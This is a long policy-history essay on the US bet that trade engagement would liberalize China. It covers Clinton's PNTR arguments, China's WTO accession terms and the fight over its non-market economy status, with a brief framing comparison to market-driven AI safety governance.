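# How the Failed Bet on Liberalizing China Through Trade Shaped Western Technology Policy, and Whether AI Governance Repeats It

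## What the bet was, and who made it

From about 1989 to 2017, the United States followed a policy of engagement with China, widening trade, diplomatic and scientific ties instead of isolating it. Presidents of both parties argued that engagement would open a huge market to American firms and help Washington win Chinese cooperation on matters such as North Korea's nuclear program. Many defenders added that it would loosen the Chinese Communist Party's control over the Chinese people, because a country that traded freely would find it hard to stay closed in other respects. Critics now call that last argument the bet.

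China became rich, and the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. In its December 2017 National Security Strategy, the first Trump administration blamed its predecessors for believing that integration into the world order would liberalize China (quoted in Thomas, *Matters of Record*, 2019). A few months later, *The Economist* wrote that the West's "25-year bet on China has failed". Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) collects this and similar verdicts. In the years that followed, Washington increasingly restricted the technology that Chinese companies could buy.

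People disagree about how far disappointment, rather than military worry or commercial rivalry, caused those limits. Some people now have a similar hope for artificial intelligence, that customers, investors and insurers will push developers toward safe systems without any law compelling them. Comparing the two hopes requires first establishing what the older one was, and the people who made the policy disagree about that with the people who later condemned it.

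Part of the disagreement is about what "liberalization" means. It means widening personal, economic or political freedom, so a government that lets people choose their own jobs has liberalized a little. Democratization, meaning competitive elections, is its strongest form. An official who promised liberalization was not necessarily promising democratization, though listeners could easily hear it that way.

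### Engagement and export controls

President George H. W. Bush brought the word "engagement" into China policy after June 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing and many in Congress wanted to punish the Chinese government. The journalist James Mann, who had been in Beijing for the crackdown, recalled in a 2018 interview, Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed*, that the word at first meant only that American officials would go on meeting Chinese ones. In the Clinton years, on his account, it also came to mean opening up China's political system. The China scholar David Shambaugh thinks this "elasticity" was the beauty of the concept. Davis (2025), in *What Happened to “Engagement” with China?*, a review of Shambaugh's history of the policy, describes a range from regular contact between the two governments to a more democratic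 China.

The bet centered on trade. Under a 1974 law, countries with state-controlled economies could have ordinary American tariff rates only if they allowed free emigration, and China's access to those rates came up for renewal every year. The rates were misleadingly called "most-favored-nation" treatment until 1998, when a new law changed the term to "normal trade relations", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*. Each renewal gave Congress an occasion to argue about Chinese prisons, Tibet and missile sales. Permanent normal trade relations, or PNTR, would end the yearly review.

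Throughout the period of engagement, Washington kept export controls, which are laws requiring a government license to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. American companies wanted to launch commercial satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, but each launch carried the risk that American engineers would teach Chinese ones something useful for missiles. In *Remarks by the President on U.S.-China Relations in the 21st Century*, Clinton (1998) described the compromise: the government licensed the launches, and the Defense Department drew up a safeguard plan for each. He added that some of these satellites beamed CNN into China. A government that seriously hoped to change Chinese politics thus had a political reason, as well as a commercial one, to approve the launches despite the military risk.

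### The argument of March 2000

Clinton (2000) stated that hope most fully in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, a speech he gave in Washington on March 8, the day he sent Congress the PNTR bill. The United States had agreed terms the previous autumn for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that sets trade rules and judges disputes over them. Clinton pointed out that Congress could not keep China out and could only decide whether Americans would share in the benefits. Much of the speech concerns those benefits. He said Chinese tariffs would fall by half or more in five years, while the United States would only have to keep its own market as open as before.

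Then he turned to the critics who asked why America should reward a government that jails its opponents. His answer runs through five steps.

1. WTO entry lowers the barriers that protect state-owned firms, and the state's share of the economy shrinks.
2. People who leave those firms stop depending on the state for their livelihoods, so it has "fewer instruments" for controlling them.
3. Cheaper phones and internet connections spread information that the state does not supply.
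4. People who can realize their own ambitions "will demand a greater say".
5. The party faces a choice about political reform sooner than it otherwise would, with stronger reasons to choose well.

The early steps describe an observable mechanism. Clinton explained that under the old system, a Chinese citizen woke in a government-owned home, worked in a government factory and read a government newspaper. The workplace also ran the school, the clinic and the food shop, and the party could punish a troublemaker through any of them. If the party lost control of the workplace, it would lose much of that power too. State firms still received nearly 60 percent of investment and 80 percent of business lending, so the party had much of that control left to lose.

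The weak step in the argument is the last one, that a party under pressure would give way. Clinton's evidence for it was the industrial city of Shenyang, where failing state firms had left people without jobs or benefits and a large protest had broken out. The local government responded by letting some residents vote in local elections, though the party chose both the candidates and the voters. A party official there explained that improving "social control" required giving the masses a say. Clinton predicted that the official would find he could not put the genie of freedom back in the bottle, but nothing in the story shows that the official was wrong to see voting as a means of control. The argument gives a reason to expect pressure on the party, but it doesn't establish whether the party would concede, concede a little in order to hold on, or crack down.

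Clinton did ask why China's leaders would accept such a risk, and his answer was shrewd. He reasoned that opening the market might bring unemployment, unrest and demands for freedom, but keeping it closed would deprive the economy of investment, which could be even more destabilizing. This gives the party a strong motive to open the economy but none to share power, and it suggests that the party's overriding aim is to survive.

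Clinton both hedged and overreached in the speech. He said WTO membership would not create "a free society in China overnight" or guarantee that China would choose political reform. Change would need outside support for China's human rights campaigners as well as pressure from within, and he cited his government's sanction under a religious freedom law and its resolution at the UN condemning China's record. Yet he also said that in a knowledge economy innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand". He did not say when to expect results. His working claim was that membership would move China in the right direction more than rejection would, but nobody can observe how China would have developed if Congress had voted no.

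### From Tiananmen to the end of the human rights condition

The argument was eleven years old by then. The day after the killings, Bush (1989), in *George H.W. Bush, Press Conference, June 5, 1989*, suspended weapons sales and military visits but left ordinary trade alone. He said commercial contact had helped produce the protesters' demands, and that as people acquire commercial incentives "the move to democracy becomes more inexorable". Two years later, in a Yale commencement address (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), he said the case for normal trade was above all moral. He argued that South Korea and Taiwan had grown rich through trade and then ended authoritarian rule, and that no country had found a way to import goods while stopping ideas at the border, so "change will inevitably come to China". Revoking China's trade status, he added, would hurt the southern province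 of Guangdong, where private business and defiance of Beijing were strongest.

This may not have been his real motive. Davis reports that Shambaugh, who read declassified papers from Bush's presidency, concludes that Bush put national interests ahead of moral indignation or any attempt to pressure the regime until it fell.

Clinton initially opposed the bet. In *Statement on Most-Favored-Nation Trade Status for China*, Clinton (1993) announced that China would keep its tariff rates for another year, and after that only if it improved its human rights record. The White House's *Executive Order 12850* required China to satisfy Washington on free emigration and prison labor. It also required "overall, significant progress" in five areas, including accounting for political prisoners, humane treatment of inmates, and protection of Tibet's heritage. The Secretary of State had to report before June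 3, 1994. Clinton already said he was hopeful that economic reform would bring greater political freedom, but he was not relying on it.

In *The President's News Conference*, Clinton (1994) acknowledged that China had not met the terms by the deadline, but he renewed the tariff rates anyway and permanently ended the link between trade and human rights. He argued that no other country had joined the American threat, and that a proud government would resist doing even the right thing if it seemed to be yielding to foreigners. He also needed China's help over North Korea, and he cited $8 billion of yearly exports and the 150,000 jobs they supported. He denied bowing to business, but the denial is hard to accept in full. When his Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, went to Beijing that year to press for change, Premier Li Peng told him that American executives had said they were lobbying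 the administration to back off, according to the *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Davis cites.

Clinton kept the sanctions that dated from Tiananmen, banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition, and promised a voluntary code of principles for American companies in China. But the expectation that trade would free China was now the center of policy, and the policy had lost its only test. When a reporter asked what timetable and standards he would use to decide whether the new approach was working, Clinton said he wanted a human rights agenda "not hobbled by timetables which may be artificial". GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that year in *International Trade* that no one could easily assess what renewal without clear progress would do to human rights in China.

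In January 1997, a reporter told Clinton that his own government's human rights report would find all of China's active dissidents in jail or exile, and asked whether engagement had failed. According to the transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), Clinton conceded that progress had fallen short of his hopes. But he said the time horizon for judging China had "to be broadened a little bit", and that liberty would grow there just as the Berlin Wall had eventually fallen: "I just think it's inevitable." Two days later, a *New York Times* editorial, reported in the newsletter Taiwan Communiqué (1997), warned against building a passive policy on such an optimistic prospect.

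### What officials promised

The best-known criticism of the bet is a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article by Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both served in Democratic administrations. They wrote that "diplomatic and commercial engagement have not brought political and economic openness", and that policymakers had seen such openness as inevitable. Mann had made the case a decade earlier in *The China Fantasy*, which asked what would follow if China became rich, joined the world economy and stayed a one-party state. He told Axios that political change "was never in the running" because the party would not give up power and had violently rejected reform from within in 1989, when it ousted its reformist leader Zhao Ziyong. He thought the assumption that China would liberalize did harm because it comforted officials and kept them from preparing for other outcomes.

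Joseph Nye, a political scientist who supported engagement, wrote in a 2018 Foreign Affairs reply to Campbell and Ratner that the West had bet on China's heading toward democracy and a market economy. He thought the odds had looked reasonable. Modernization theory held that a growing middle class would demand more liberties as income approached about $10,000 per person, and South Korea had recently seemed to confirm this.

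Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, calls the indictment a caricature. He argues that officials expected Chinese society to become freer in its tastes, careers and opinions, but did not regard a freer government as inevitable, because the party had the power and the motive to prevent it. He cites Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, who told senators in 1997 that political progress would be "gradual, at best, and is by no means inevitable". He also cites Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, who said in 2000 that bringing China into the WTO was not by itself a human rights policy, and Robert Kapp, who ran the main business lobby for PNTR and testified that the bill was "not going to create a multi-party electoral democracy in Beijing". Thomas reaches a similar view from Clinton's four big China speeches and seven yearly security strategies,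 which focus on weapons, trade and regional stability and do not mention Chinese democracy as a goal. William Overholt, a former board member of the American Chamber of Commerce in Hong Kong, which had lobbied for China's trade status, goes furthest. In The Hill's *Was US-China engagement premised on Chinese political liberalization?* he dismisses presidential talk of liberalizing China as "political hyperbole in marketing moments".

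These writers have shown that no single prediction of democracy governed American policy, but not that nobody made one. Johnston reads Clinton's "inevitable" of 1997 as a forecast of pressure on the regime, and quotes him as predicting a growing "spirit of liberty". The official transcript has "sphere of liberty", which sounds more like actual freedoms than a mood. A remark in one of Johnston's own notes is even harder to reconcile with his reading. In October 2000 Berger said that membership of NAFTA, the North American trade pact, had eroded the economic base of one-party rule in Mexico, and that WTO membership, together with outside support for human rights, could help do the same in China. The claim is hedged, but it is about the end of one-party rule. Thomas suggests that Clinton turned up the emotion in March 2000 to win over a skeptical Congress, which is a reason to doubt that he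 believed every word, but also a reason to think that the public heard the more emotional version.

The quotations fall into three versions of the bet. In the strong version, trade brings political freedom sooner or later, whatever the party wants. Bush said this in 1989 and 1991, and Clinton came close to saying it in 1997 and in his sentence about the knowledge economy. In the moderate version, trade makes society freer and raises the demand for reform, and the party may yield if outsiders keep pressing. This was the usual official position, and many conservatives shared it. Clinton held it in 1998, when he denied that commerce alone would inevitably bring freedom. The Heritage Foundation's *Priorities for the President At the China Summit* argued that trade with private citizens could erode the state's control but could not deal with every abuse. In the weak version, trade and contact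 serve American interests and improve China's conduct abroad, and freedom inside China is a bonus. The diplomat Chas Freeman, who worked on China policy from Nixon's time to Clinton's, remembered the bet this way.

One-party rule in 2018 counts heavily against the strong version, although its believers never set a date and could always say that change needed more time. It doesn't count against the weak version, since China had signed the nuclear test ban treaty and joined other arms control agreements, and trade had boomed. The moderate version is harder to judge. Johnston cites surveys in which urban, educated and well-traveled Chinese hold more liberal views on average than their compatriots, and he counts this as a correct prediction. The government did not become more liberal, however, and Robert Gates, a former defense secretary and CIA director, has suggested a connection. He told Davis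 that private entrepreneurs were becoming rival centers of power and that Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, set out to reverse this. If Gates is right, trade did bring the social changes that were supposed to lead to political reform, but the government responded to them by tightening its control.

Johnston's evidence also weakens the moderate version, which held that political change required outside pressure. He writes that Washington applied little pressure and gave human rights a low priority. He offers this as a defense, arguing that a policy cannot fail at something it hardly attempted. But if pressure was necessary and mostly absent, any remaining hope of reform had to rest on trade alone, which is the strong version that officials said they did not hold.

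### Four questions for a convergence assumption

A convergence assumption is a policy's premise that another actor's own incentives will lead it to behave as hoped, without compulsion. The strong version of the bet fits this definition fully. The moderate version applies the assumption to Chinese society but not quite to the Communist Party, and the weak version applies it only to China's behavior abroad. Such premises are common and often sound. For example, most governments rely on shopkeepers' wish for repeat customers to keep most shops honest. Four questions help distinguish the sound premises from the rest.

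1. By what steps should the change follow?
2. Does the party that must change gain from changing?
3. What would show failure, and by when?
4. What is the fallback if it fails?

In his March 2000 speech, Clinton explained well the steps by which trade was supposed to liberalize China. He also explained how China's leaders would benefit economically, but not why they would accept political changes that stood to hurt them. He gave no dates and named no signs of failure. PNTR also removed the yearly review of China's trade status, which was the nearest thing Congress had to a fallback.

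Thomas and Johnston, who defend engagement, reply to that last point by asking what the alternative was. Both describe a shunned, hostile, nuclear-armed China that would have made more trouble on every front. They may be right that engagement was the best policy on offer. A policy can be worth following even though one of the reasons given for it is false, but the people following it need to know which reason is false, or they will not notice when to adjust.

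Writing down a test and a deadline is not enough either. The 1993 executive order had both, and a clear penalty, but it collapsed within a year. China knew that the United States did not want to impose the penalty. Revoking China's trade status would have hurt American exporters and endangered Chinese help over Korea, and the exporters themselves had told Li Peng that they were working to prevent it.

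## China's entry into the WTO

In 2000, Congress had to decide whether to grant China permanent normal trade relations (PNTR). It did not vote on China's entry into the WTO, which the organization's members decide among themselves. Charlene Barshefsky, the US Trade Representative who had negotiated the deal, explained the risk of refusing PNTR to the Senate Banking Committee that May in *China's WTO Accession and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (Barshefsky, 2000). WTO members promise one another ordinary tariff rates permanently, so if Congress kept its yearly review of China's trade status, the United States risked leaving China's concessions to its European and Asian competitors.

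The House passed the bill in May by 237 votes to 197, after Representatives Sander Levin and Doug Bereuter added a commission to monitor human rights in China. The Senate followed in September by 83 to 15. At the signing ceremony in October, Bill Archer, the Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, said that "no government can withstand the power of individuals" who have a taste of freedom (White House, *Signing of China Permanent Normal Trade Relations*, 2000). The strong version of the bet had believers in Congress as well as the White House. Clinton reminded the same audience that China still had to finish its negotiations. China joined the WTO on December 11, 2001.

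Barshefsky told the senators that PNTR meant "little real change in practice", since China had enjoyed the same rates every year since 1980. The rates did not change, but the threat of losing them disappeared. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott measured that threat in a 2016 paper. Ordinary American tariffs averaged about 4 percent in 1999, and Chinese goods would have faced about 37 percent if Congress had refused to renew the lower rates. After 2000, manufacturing jobs in the United States fell most in the industries where the threatened increase had been largest. At the signing, Clinton had stressed that American companies would be able to sell to China without moving factories there, but with the threat gone they could also move factories to China and sell the goods back to the United States.

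### What China conceded

Barshefsky described China's side of the deal as a set of "one-way" concessions. China would cut tariffs, open industries that it had closed to foreigners, and complete almost all of the changes within five years. She gave senators a long list, including these:

| | Before | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Average industrial tariff | 24.6% (1997) | 9.4% by 2005 |
| Tariff on cars | 80–100% | 25% in 2006 |
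| Tariff on beef | 45% | 12% |
| Foreign ownership of telecom services | Banned | Up to 49%, or 50% for some services |
| Foreign banks' local-currency business with Chinese individuals | Banned | Open after five years |

China's accession protocol, the treaty text that sets its special terms, contained many obligations beyond those in the ordinary WTO agreements. Few earlier newcomers had accepted any such obligations. In the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), China agreed to let markets set prices in every sector, with listed exceptions. It also agreed not to tell state trading companies how much to buy or from which country, except as WTO rules allowed. It would end export subsidies and set up tribunals independent of the agencies whose decisions they reviewed.

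A government can pressure a foreign company to share its know-how with a local firm by withholding permission to import or invest. In paragraph 7.3 of the protocol, China made an open-ended promise that neither national nor local authorities would make such permission depend on technology transfer, local purchasing, export targets or research done in China.

Barshefsky expected the commitments to open markets, advance the rule of law in China and set a precedent for accepting international standards in other fields. She pointed out that Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, and Bao Tong, a reformer whom the Communist Party had jailed after Tiananmen, both supported PNTR. The legal scholar Karen Halverson argued that accession had locked in China's economic reforms and might in time weaken the Communist Party's control.

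Supporters who wanted WTO entry to lock in China's reforms relied on treaty obligations as well as incentives. They expected these obligations to bind later Chinese leaders who might not want reform. The case for entry therefore rested only partly on an assumption of convergence. Other governments could hold China to its written commitments, but could only hope for changes beyond them.

Barshefsky took enforcement seriously. She told senators that China had never before submitted its decisions to impartial review, and that 135 other members could now enforce its promises, which the United States had previously tried to do alone. The administration asked Congress for $22 million for monitoring and enforcement. The United States also kept its own trade laws, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it judges unfair.

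### Protections with an end date

Three of the protocol's special protections for China's trading partners were temporary.

- **Yearly review.** WTO committees would examine China's compliance every year for eight years and hold a final review in the tenth, which fell in 2011.
- **Special safeguard.** If imports of a Chinese product surged and threatened to injure a member's own producers, that member could limit them, on easier terms than the usual WTO rules allow. This right ended after 12 years, in December 2013.
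- **Non-market economy method.** In anti-dumping cases, section 15 let members disregard Chinese prices unless the producers could show that they worked under market conditions. The provision that most clearly gave this permission expired after 15 years, in December 2016.

Section 15 could stop applying in two ways. China could show, under the importing country's own law, that it had become a market economy or that one of its industries operated on market terms. Otherwise, the provision would expire after 15 years "in any event", whether or not China had changed.

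The protocol contains no forecast that China would be a market economy by 2016. The end date may instead have been a condition of China's signature, since no government wants second-class treatment forever. Whatever the negotiators believed, other members gave up their protections on fixed dates and would have to manage without them even if China had not converged by then.

Some tools had no expiry date, including the ban on conditioning investment approvals and a rule on subsidies. Ordinarily a government can act against a foreign subsidy only if it goes to a specific company, industry or group of either. *Import Related Issues*, a US Commerce Department fact sheet, explains that subsidies going mainly to China's state-owned firms count as specific even if those firms span many industries. Members could also measure Chinese subsidies against prices outside China when Chinese prices were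 not a reliable benchmark. How much governments lost when the other clauses expired depends partly on whether they used the tools that remained.

### What the method does to a duty

A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than its "normal value", usually its price at home. The importing country may then add a duty equal to the gap:

duty rate = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price

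In a hypothetical case, a Chinese factory sells a bicycle frame to American buyers for $50 and the same frame at home for $52. If American officials accept the home price, the duty is (52 − 50) ÷ 50, or 4 percent, which is $2 a frame.

If they treat China as a non-market economy, they ignore the $52. They count the inputs the factory uses to make a frame and value them at prices from a market economy with a similar income level.

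| Input per frame | Quantity | Price in stand-in country | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 6 kg | $4.50 per kg | $27 |
| Labor | 4 hours | $5.00 per hour | $20 |
| Electricity | 30 kWh | $0.10 per kWh | $3 |
| Overhead and profit | 40% of the above | | $20 |
| **Normal value** | | | **$70** |

The duty is now (70 − 50) ÷ 50, or 40 percent, so the frame costs the importer $70 instead of $52, even though the factory has not changed anything.

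The method helps officials detect subsidies. If a state-owned smelter sells the factory cheap aluminum because the government wants a large bicycle industry, the Chinese price of the frame hides that help, and the stand-in price reveals it. But the method can also penalize a factory whose costs are low without government help, and the result depends heavily on the country that officials choose. If they use a country where aluminum is $4.00 and labor is $3.00, the same calculation gives a normal value of $54.60 and a duty of 9.2 percent. Chinese exporters had strong reasons to want the method ended, and their American competitors had equally strong reasons to keep it.

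### Tariffs fell, and the state stayed

China kept the promises that were easiest to measure. A 2018 Chinese government white paper on its WTO membership reports that the average tariff across all goods fell from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.8 percent in 2010. Even the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), a critic of China's trade practices, accepts that China had taken steps to implement the last of its key commitments by 2006. But USTR's *2017 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance*, published in January 2018, describes China as having turned away from markets.

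In USTR's account, the leaders who negotiated entry wanted the economy to rely more on market signals, and had begun a rapid reform of state firms in the 1990s. Their successors took over in 2003 and created a powerful agency to hold the state's shares in its largest companies. They merged state firms to make them stronger and built up national champions. In 2013, a year after Xi Jinping became party leader, the party promised to give markets a "decisive" role, but USTR found that the state's role grew. Two years later, the government launched Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign products with Chinese ones in ten advanced industries, backed by large amounts of government money.

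In Clinton's argument, political change would begin with a shrinking state sector. The economist Nicholas Lardy found that private firms drove most of China's growth until about 2012, and that bank lending then swung sharply back toward state firms. So that first step did happen for a decade or so, until the leadership chose to reverse it, and nothing in the WTO agreements obliged China to keep privatizing.

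Pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology also persisted, though rarely in a form that paragraph 7.3 plainly forbids. The entry deal let China keep capping foreign ownership in some industries, such as telecommunications, so foreign companies needed a Chinese partner to operate in them. The partner could ask for technology as a condition of joining, and officials with wide discretion over permits could let the company know that cooperation would help. The resulting contract was formally voluntary. According to USTR, foreign companies described such demands in confidence, and some officials made them "without fear of legal challenge".

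China promised Washington at four high-level meetings between 2010 and 2014 that companies could decide for themselves whether to transfer technology. USTR concluded that Chinese officials kept pressing them to transfer it. Beijing has always replied that these are commercial bargains that companies accept because the Chinese market is worth it. This is partly true, since many companies benefited from the exchange. But only the government can grant access to that market, so these are not ordinary commercial bargains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026), some American firms met Beijing's terms by partnering with state companies and giving them advanced technology to help develop the C919, China's single-aisle airliner.

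### The fight over section 15

As December 2016 approached, lawyers argued about how much of China's non-market economy treatment would remain. *The Treatment of China as a Non Market Economy Country After 2016* (2015), by the American law firm Wiley Rein, bases its argument on the exact wording of paragraphs 15(a) and 15(d). In *China and the Non-Market Economy Treatment in Anti-Dumping Cases*, Nedumpara and Subramanian asked whether importing countries could keep using stand-in prices at all.

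Paragraph 15(a) allows an importing country to use either Chinese prices or some other method, "based on the following rules". Rule (i) requires officials to use Chinese prices when producers clearly show that market conditions prevail in their industry. Rule (ii) let officials use another method when producers could not show this. Paragraph 15(d) ended rule (ii) after 15 years and left rule (i) in place.

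China argued that the permission had expired, so other WTO members now had to use Chinese prices. USTR replied that ordinary anti-dumping law had never required members to compare export prices with non-market prices. On that view, section 15 only spelled out a right that members already had.

Under either reading, part of the text has little effect. If China was right, rule (i) became pointless, because no producer needs to prove market conditions to get treatment that everyone receives. If the United States was right, the expiry China had insisted on changed almost nothing. I find it hard to believe that China would have bargained for a date with no consequences, but the drafters could have ended all of 15(a) after 15 years and did not.

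China filed complaints against the United States and the European Union on December 12, 2016, the day after the deadline, but pursued only the EU case. While that case was under way, the EU replaced its list of non-market countries with a rule that lets officials set aside prices in any country where the state significantly distorts them, which in practice meant mainly China. In June 2019 China asked the panel to stop work, and trade lawyers widely took this as a sign that the panel's confidential draft had ruled against China. The case lapsed in June 2020 under a WTO rule that ends suspended cases after a year. No ruling has settled what section 15 now means, and the United States still uses stand-in prices.

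### The verdict of January 2018 and the Section 301 tariffs

In its January 2018 report, USTR concluded that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO" on terms that had failed to produce an open, market-oriented economy. In the report's overview, USTR does not criticize China for failing to hold elections.

USTR also came close to stating the failed convergence assumption outright. WTO members, it wrote, "are supposed to be moving toward market-based outcomes voluntarily", and nobody had expected enforcement to matter so much for any member. USTR added that enforcement alone could never have much effect on an economy of China's size unless its government was truly committed to market competition, and it called it naive to think that filing more WTO cases would solve the problem.

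In March 2018, under the first Trump administration, USTR published the findings of a Section 301 investigation into Chinese technology practices. It accused China of using ownership limits and approvals to extract technology, imposing unfair licensing rules on foreign companies, directing Chinese firms to buy foreign ones for their technology, and supporting hacking to steal trade secrets. Starting in July, the administration imposed tariffs in stages, eventually covering about $370 billion of yearly imports from China, and China retaliated.

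In a January 2020 truce known as the Phase One deal, China again promised not to force technology transfer and agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. By the economist Chad Bown's count, it bought less than 60 percent of the total it had committed to. The Biden administration kept the tariffs.

A WTO panel ruled in September 2020 that the first rounds of American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges left because the United States had been blocking new appointments. The appeal has been pending ever since. American officials had once promised senators that WTO membership would make China answerable to impartial review, but blocking the appointments made the United States itself much harder to hold to account.

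### Weak rules or unused rules

The best-known explanation of why the WTO struggled with China is "The 'China, Inc.' Challenge to Global Trade Governance", a 2016 article by Mark Wu, a trade lawyer at Harvard. Wu argued that WTO litigation worked well enough in conventional disputes, but not in those that arose from China's unusual economic structure. The state owns the largest companies and banks, the party appoints their executives, and private firms depend on good relations with the state and the party. WTO law was written for economies where it is usually clear whether a company belongs to the state.

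Under WTO subsidy rules, if a state-owned steelmaker sells cheap steel to a carmaker, the discount counts as a subsidy only if the steelmaker is a "public body". In 2011 the Appellate Body held that majority state ownership is not enough by itself, and that the company must exercise governmental authority. Proving this for each supplier is difficult because it takes a great deal of evidence, much of it in Chinese government files.

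James Bacchus, a former WTO Appellate Body judge, responded to USTR in a 2018 Cato Institute paper written with Simon Lester and Huan Zhu. They found that China had a reasonably good record of complying with WTO rulings against it, and argued that governments should bring many more cases, including some based on the extra commitments in its accession protocol.

At least some of the protection that Barshefsky had won went to waste because presidents chose not to use it. The special safeguard was designed for surges of Chinese imports, but President George W. Bush turned down every request for relief that reached him. Barack Obama used it once, in 2009, against Chinese tires, and China challenged him at the WTO and lost. The safeguard expired while import surges from China were still a political grievance.

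WTO complaints about China's technology policies have had some success. In 2018 the United States and the EU each complained about Chinese rules that gave foreign owners worse terms when they licensed technology in China, and China amended the rules the following year. Starting in 2020, Chinese courts ordered some foreign patent holders not to sue in other countries, with fines of up to 1 million yuan a day for disobeying. These orders helped Chinese phone makers that were negotiating royalties. The EU complained in 2022, and in July 2025 arbitrators ruled that China's policy broke WTO rules on intellectual property. The EU had filed a separate complaint in January 2025 about Chinese courts setting worldwide royalty rates.

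All these cases concerned written rules or court orders. No WTO panel has ruled on whether Chinese officials informally force companies to hand over technology. A government bringing such a case would need companies to testify, and those companies would still need permits from the officials they accused.

USTR later conceded much of Wu's point. *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the agency attributed the "vast majority of the harm" to the daily effects of China's state-led economy, not to breaches of WTO rules. Even perfect compliance would therefore not have satisfied Washington. The unused tools might have helped win more cases and slow some imports, but they could not have made China's leaders want a smaller state.

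Both governments now use the WTO against rules they dislike and ignore it when it suits them. In December 2022 China filed a complaint against American controls on advanced chips. The United States answered that the WTO should not review national security decisions, and China has not obtained a ruling. In another case that China brought, a panel found against four American clean energy tax credits in January 2026, and USTR (2026) responded that WTO rules were "inadequate" to address China's excess factory capacity. A few months earlier China's Ministry of Commerce had published its own report on American compliance, which CGTN's *China issues 2025 report on U.S. WTO compliance* (2025) summarizes as a complaint about trade bullying and double standards.

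### Where things stood in late 2026

American officials of both parties still hold that China has not become a market economy. In her last compliance report, Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, said that after 23 years of membership China kept a state-directed approach that ran against the WTO's norms (quoted in USTR, 2025). The second Trump administration's first such report, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China’s WTO Compliance* (2026), was published in March and has separate chapters on industrial plans, state-owned firms, technology transfer and subsidies, much the same subjects that Barshefsky had negotiated. In April, USTR again listed technology transfer among its concerns about China in its yearly review of intellectual property, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

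Some members of Congress want to reverse the 2000 vote that granted China permanent normal trade relations (PNTR). In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended repealing PNTR, and bills in both chambers would do so. IANS's *US Senator proposes ending China's normal trade status, raising import tariffs* (2026) describes the newest bill, which Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, announced in November. The bill would move Chinese goods to the higher tariff schedule one year after becoming law.

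Congress also ordered the US International Trade Commission to study the likely cost of revocation. The commission reported in August that revocation would raise the tariff rate on manufactured goods by 28.8 percent, according to MLex's *USITC says revoking China trade relations would sharply increase goods tariffs* (2026). The commission also expected production to shift to countries such as Mexico, Vietnam and Taiwan, and a five-year phase-in to prevent large price rises in the first few years. Balbontin and Ostertag (2026) argued for revocation in *Comments to the US International Trade Commission*, written on behalf of a Washington technology think tank, but wanted the government to soften the side effects, particularly for industries that matter to national power.

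WTO members have also been reconsidering the premise. In December 2025, ahead of the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States circulated a paper on WTO reform, arguing that equal tariff treatment for every member suited an era when trading partners expected to converge, and that this era had passed.

Tariffs have not produced convergence either. Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, concludes that American restrictions since 2018 have done little to change China's course, at considerable cost to American companies and consumers. Kennedy and Reade (2026), in *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, add that the newest tariffs make it harder for the United States and its allies to act together against Chinese practices. Eight years of pressure have done no more than 16 years of WTO membership to persuade China's leaders to shrink the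 state's role, which weakens the claim that engagement failed because it was too soft.

In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and the administration went back to Section 301 to replace them. *Trump moves toward levying new tariff on China* (Madhani, 2026) reports that in August the administration was considering an extra 7.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods as a penalty for excess capacity, a level officials thought would not endanger the truce with Beijing. The two governments had agreed to that truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and in September 2026 they extended it to January 10, 2027. China continued to suspend a 24 percent additional tariff on American goods while keeping another of 10 percent (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods*, 2026).

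The trade truce between the United States and China depends partly on Chinese purchases of American goods. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). When China joined the WTO in 2001, the United States wanted Beijing to stop telling state trading companies how much to buy and from which country. The soybean pledge has value only if Beijing can still give those instructions.

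## Computers and satellites: export controls before 2000

The PNTR vote in 2000 concerned the goods that Americans bought from China. Washington also controlled which American technology China could buy, and it had been easing those controls on and off for 20 years. The records of decisions about these controls help show how much the hope of liberalizing China influenced the officials who made them.

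### A counterweight to Moscow

In the 1950s, the United States and its allies restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union. They coordinated the limits through CoCom, a committee of Western governments and Japan that met in Paris. Washington changed its view of China after the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979 and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In 1980 the Carter administration began allowing sales of nonlethal military equipment. The Reagan administration moved China into the licensing group for friendly countries that were not U.S. allies in 1983, and later agreed to fit Chinese fighter jets with American radar.

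*Balancing Conflicting Security Interests* (Meijer 2015), which draws on declassified documents and interviews, finds that Washington had other motives besides the one usually given, playing a "China card" against the Soviet Union. Officials did not want to strengthen China's offensive forces against America's friends in Asia, and they weighed how arms sales would affect talks with Moscow and China's willingness to cooperate on nuclear proliferation. None of these motives concerned how China governed itself.

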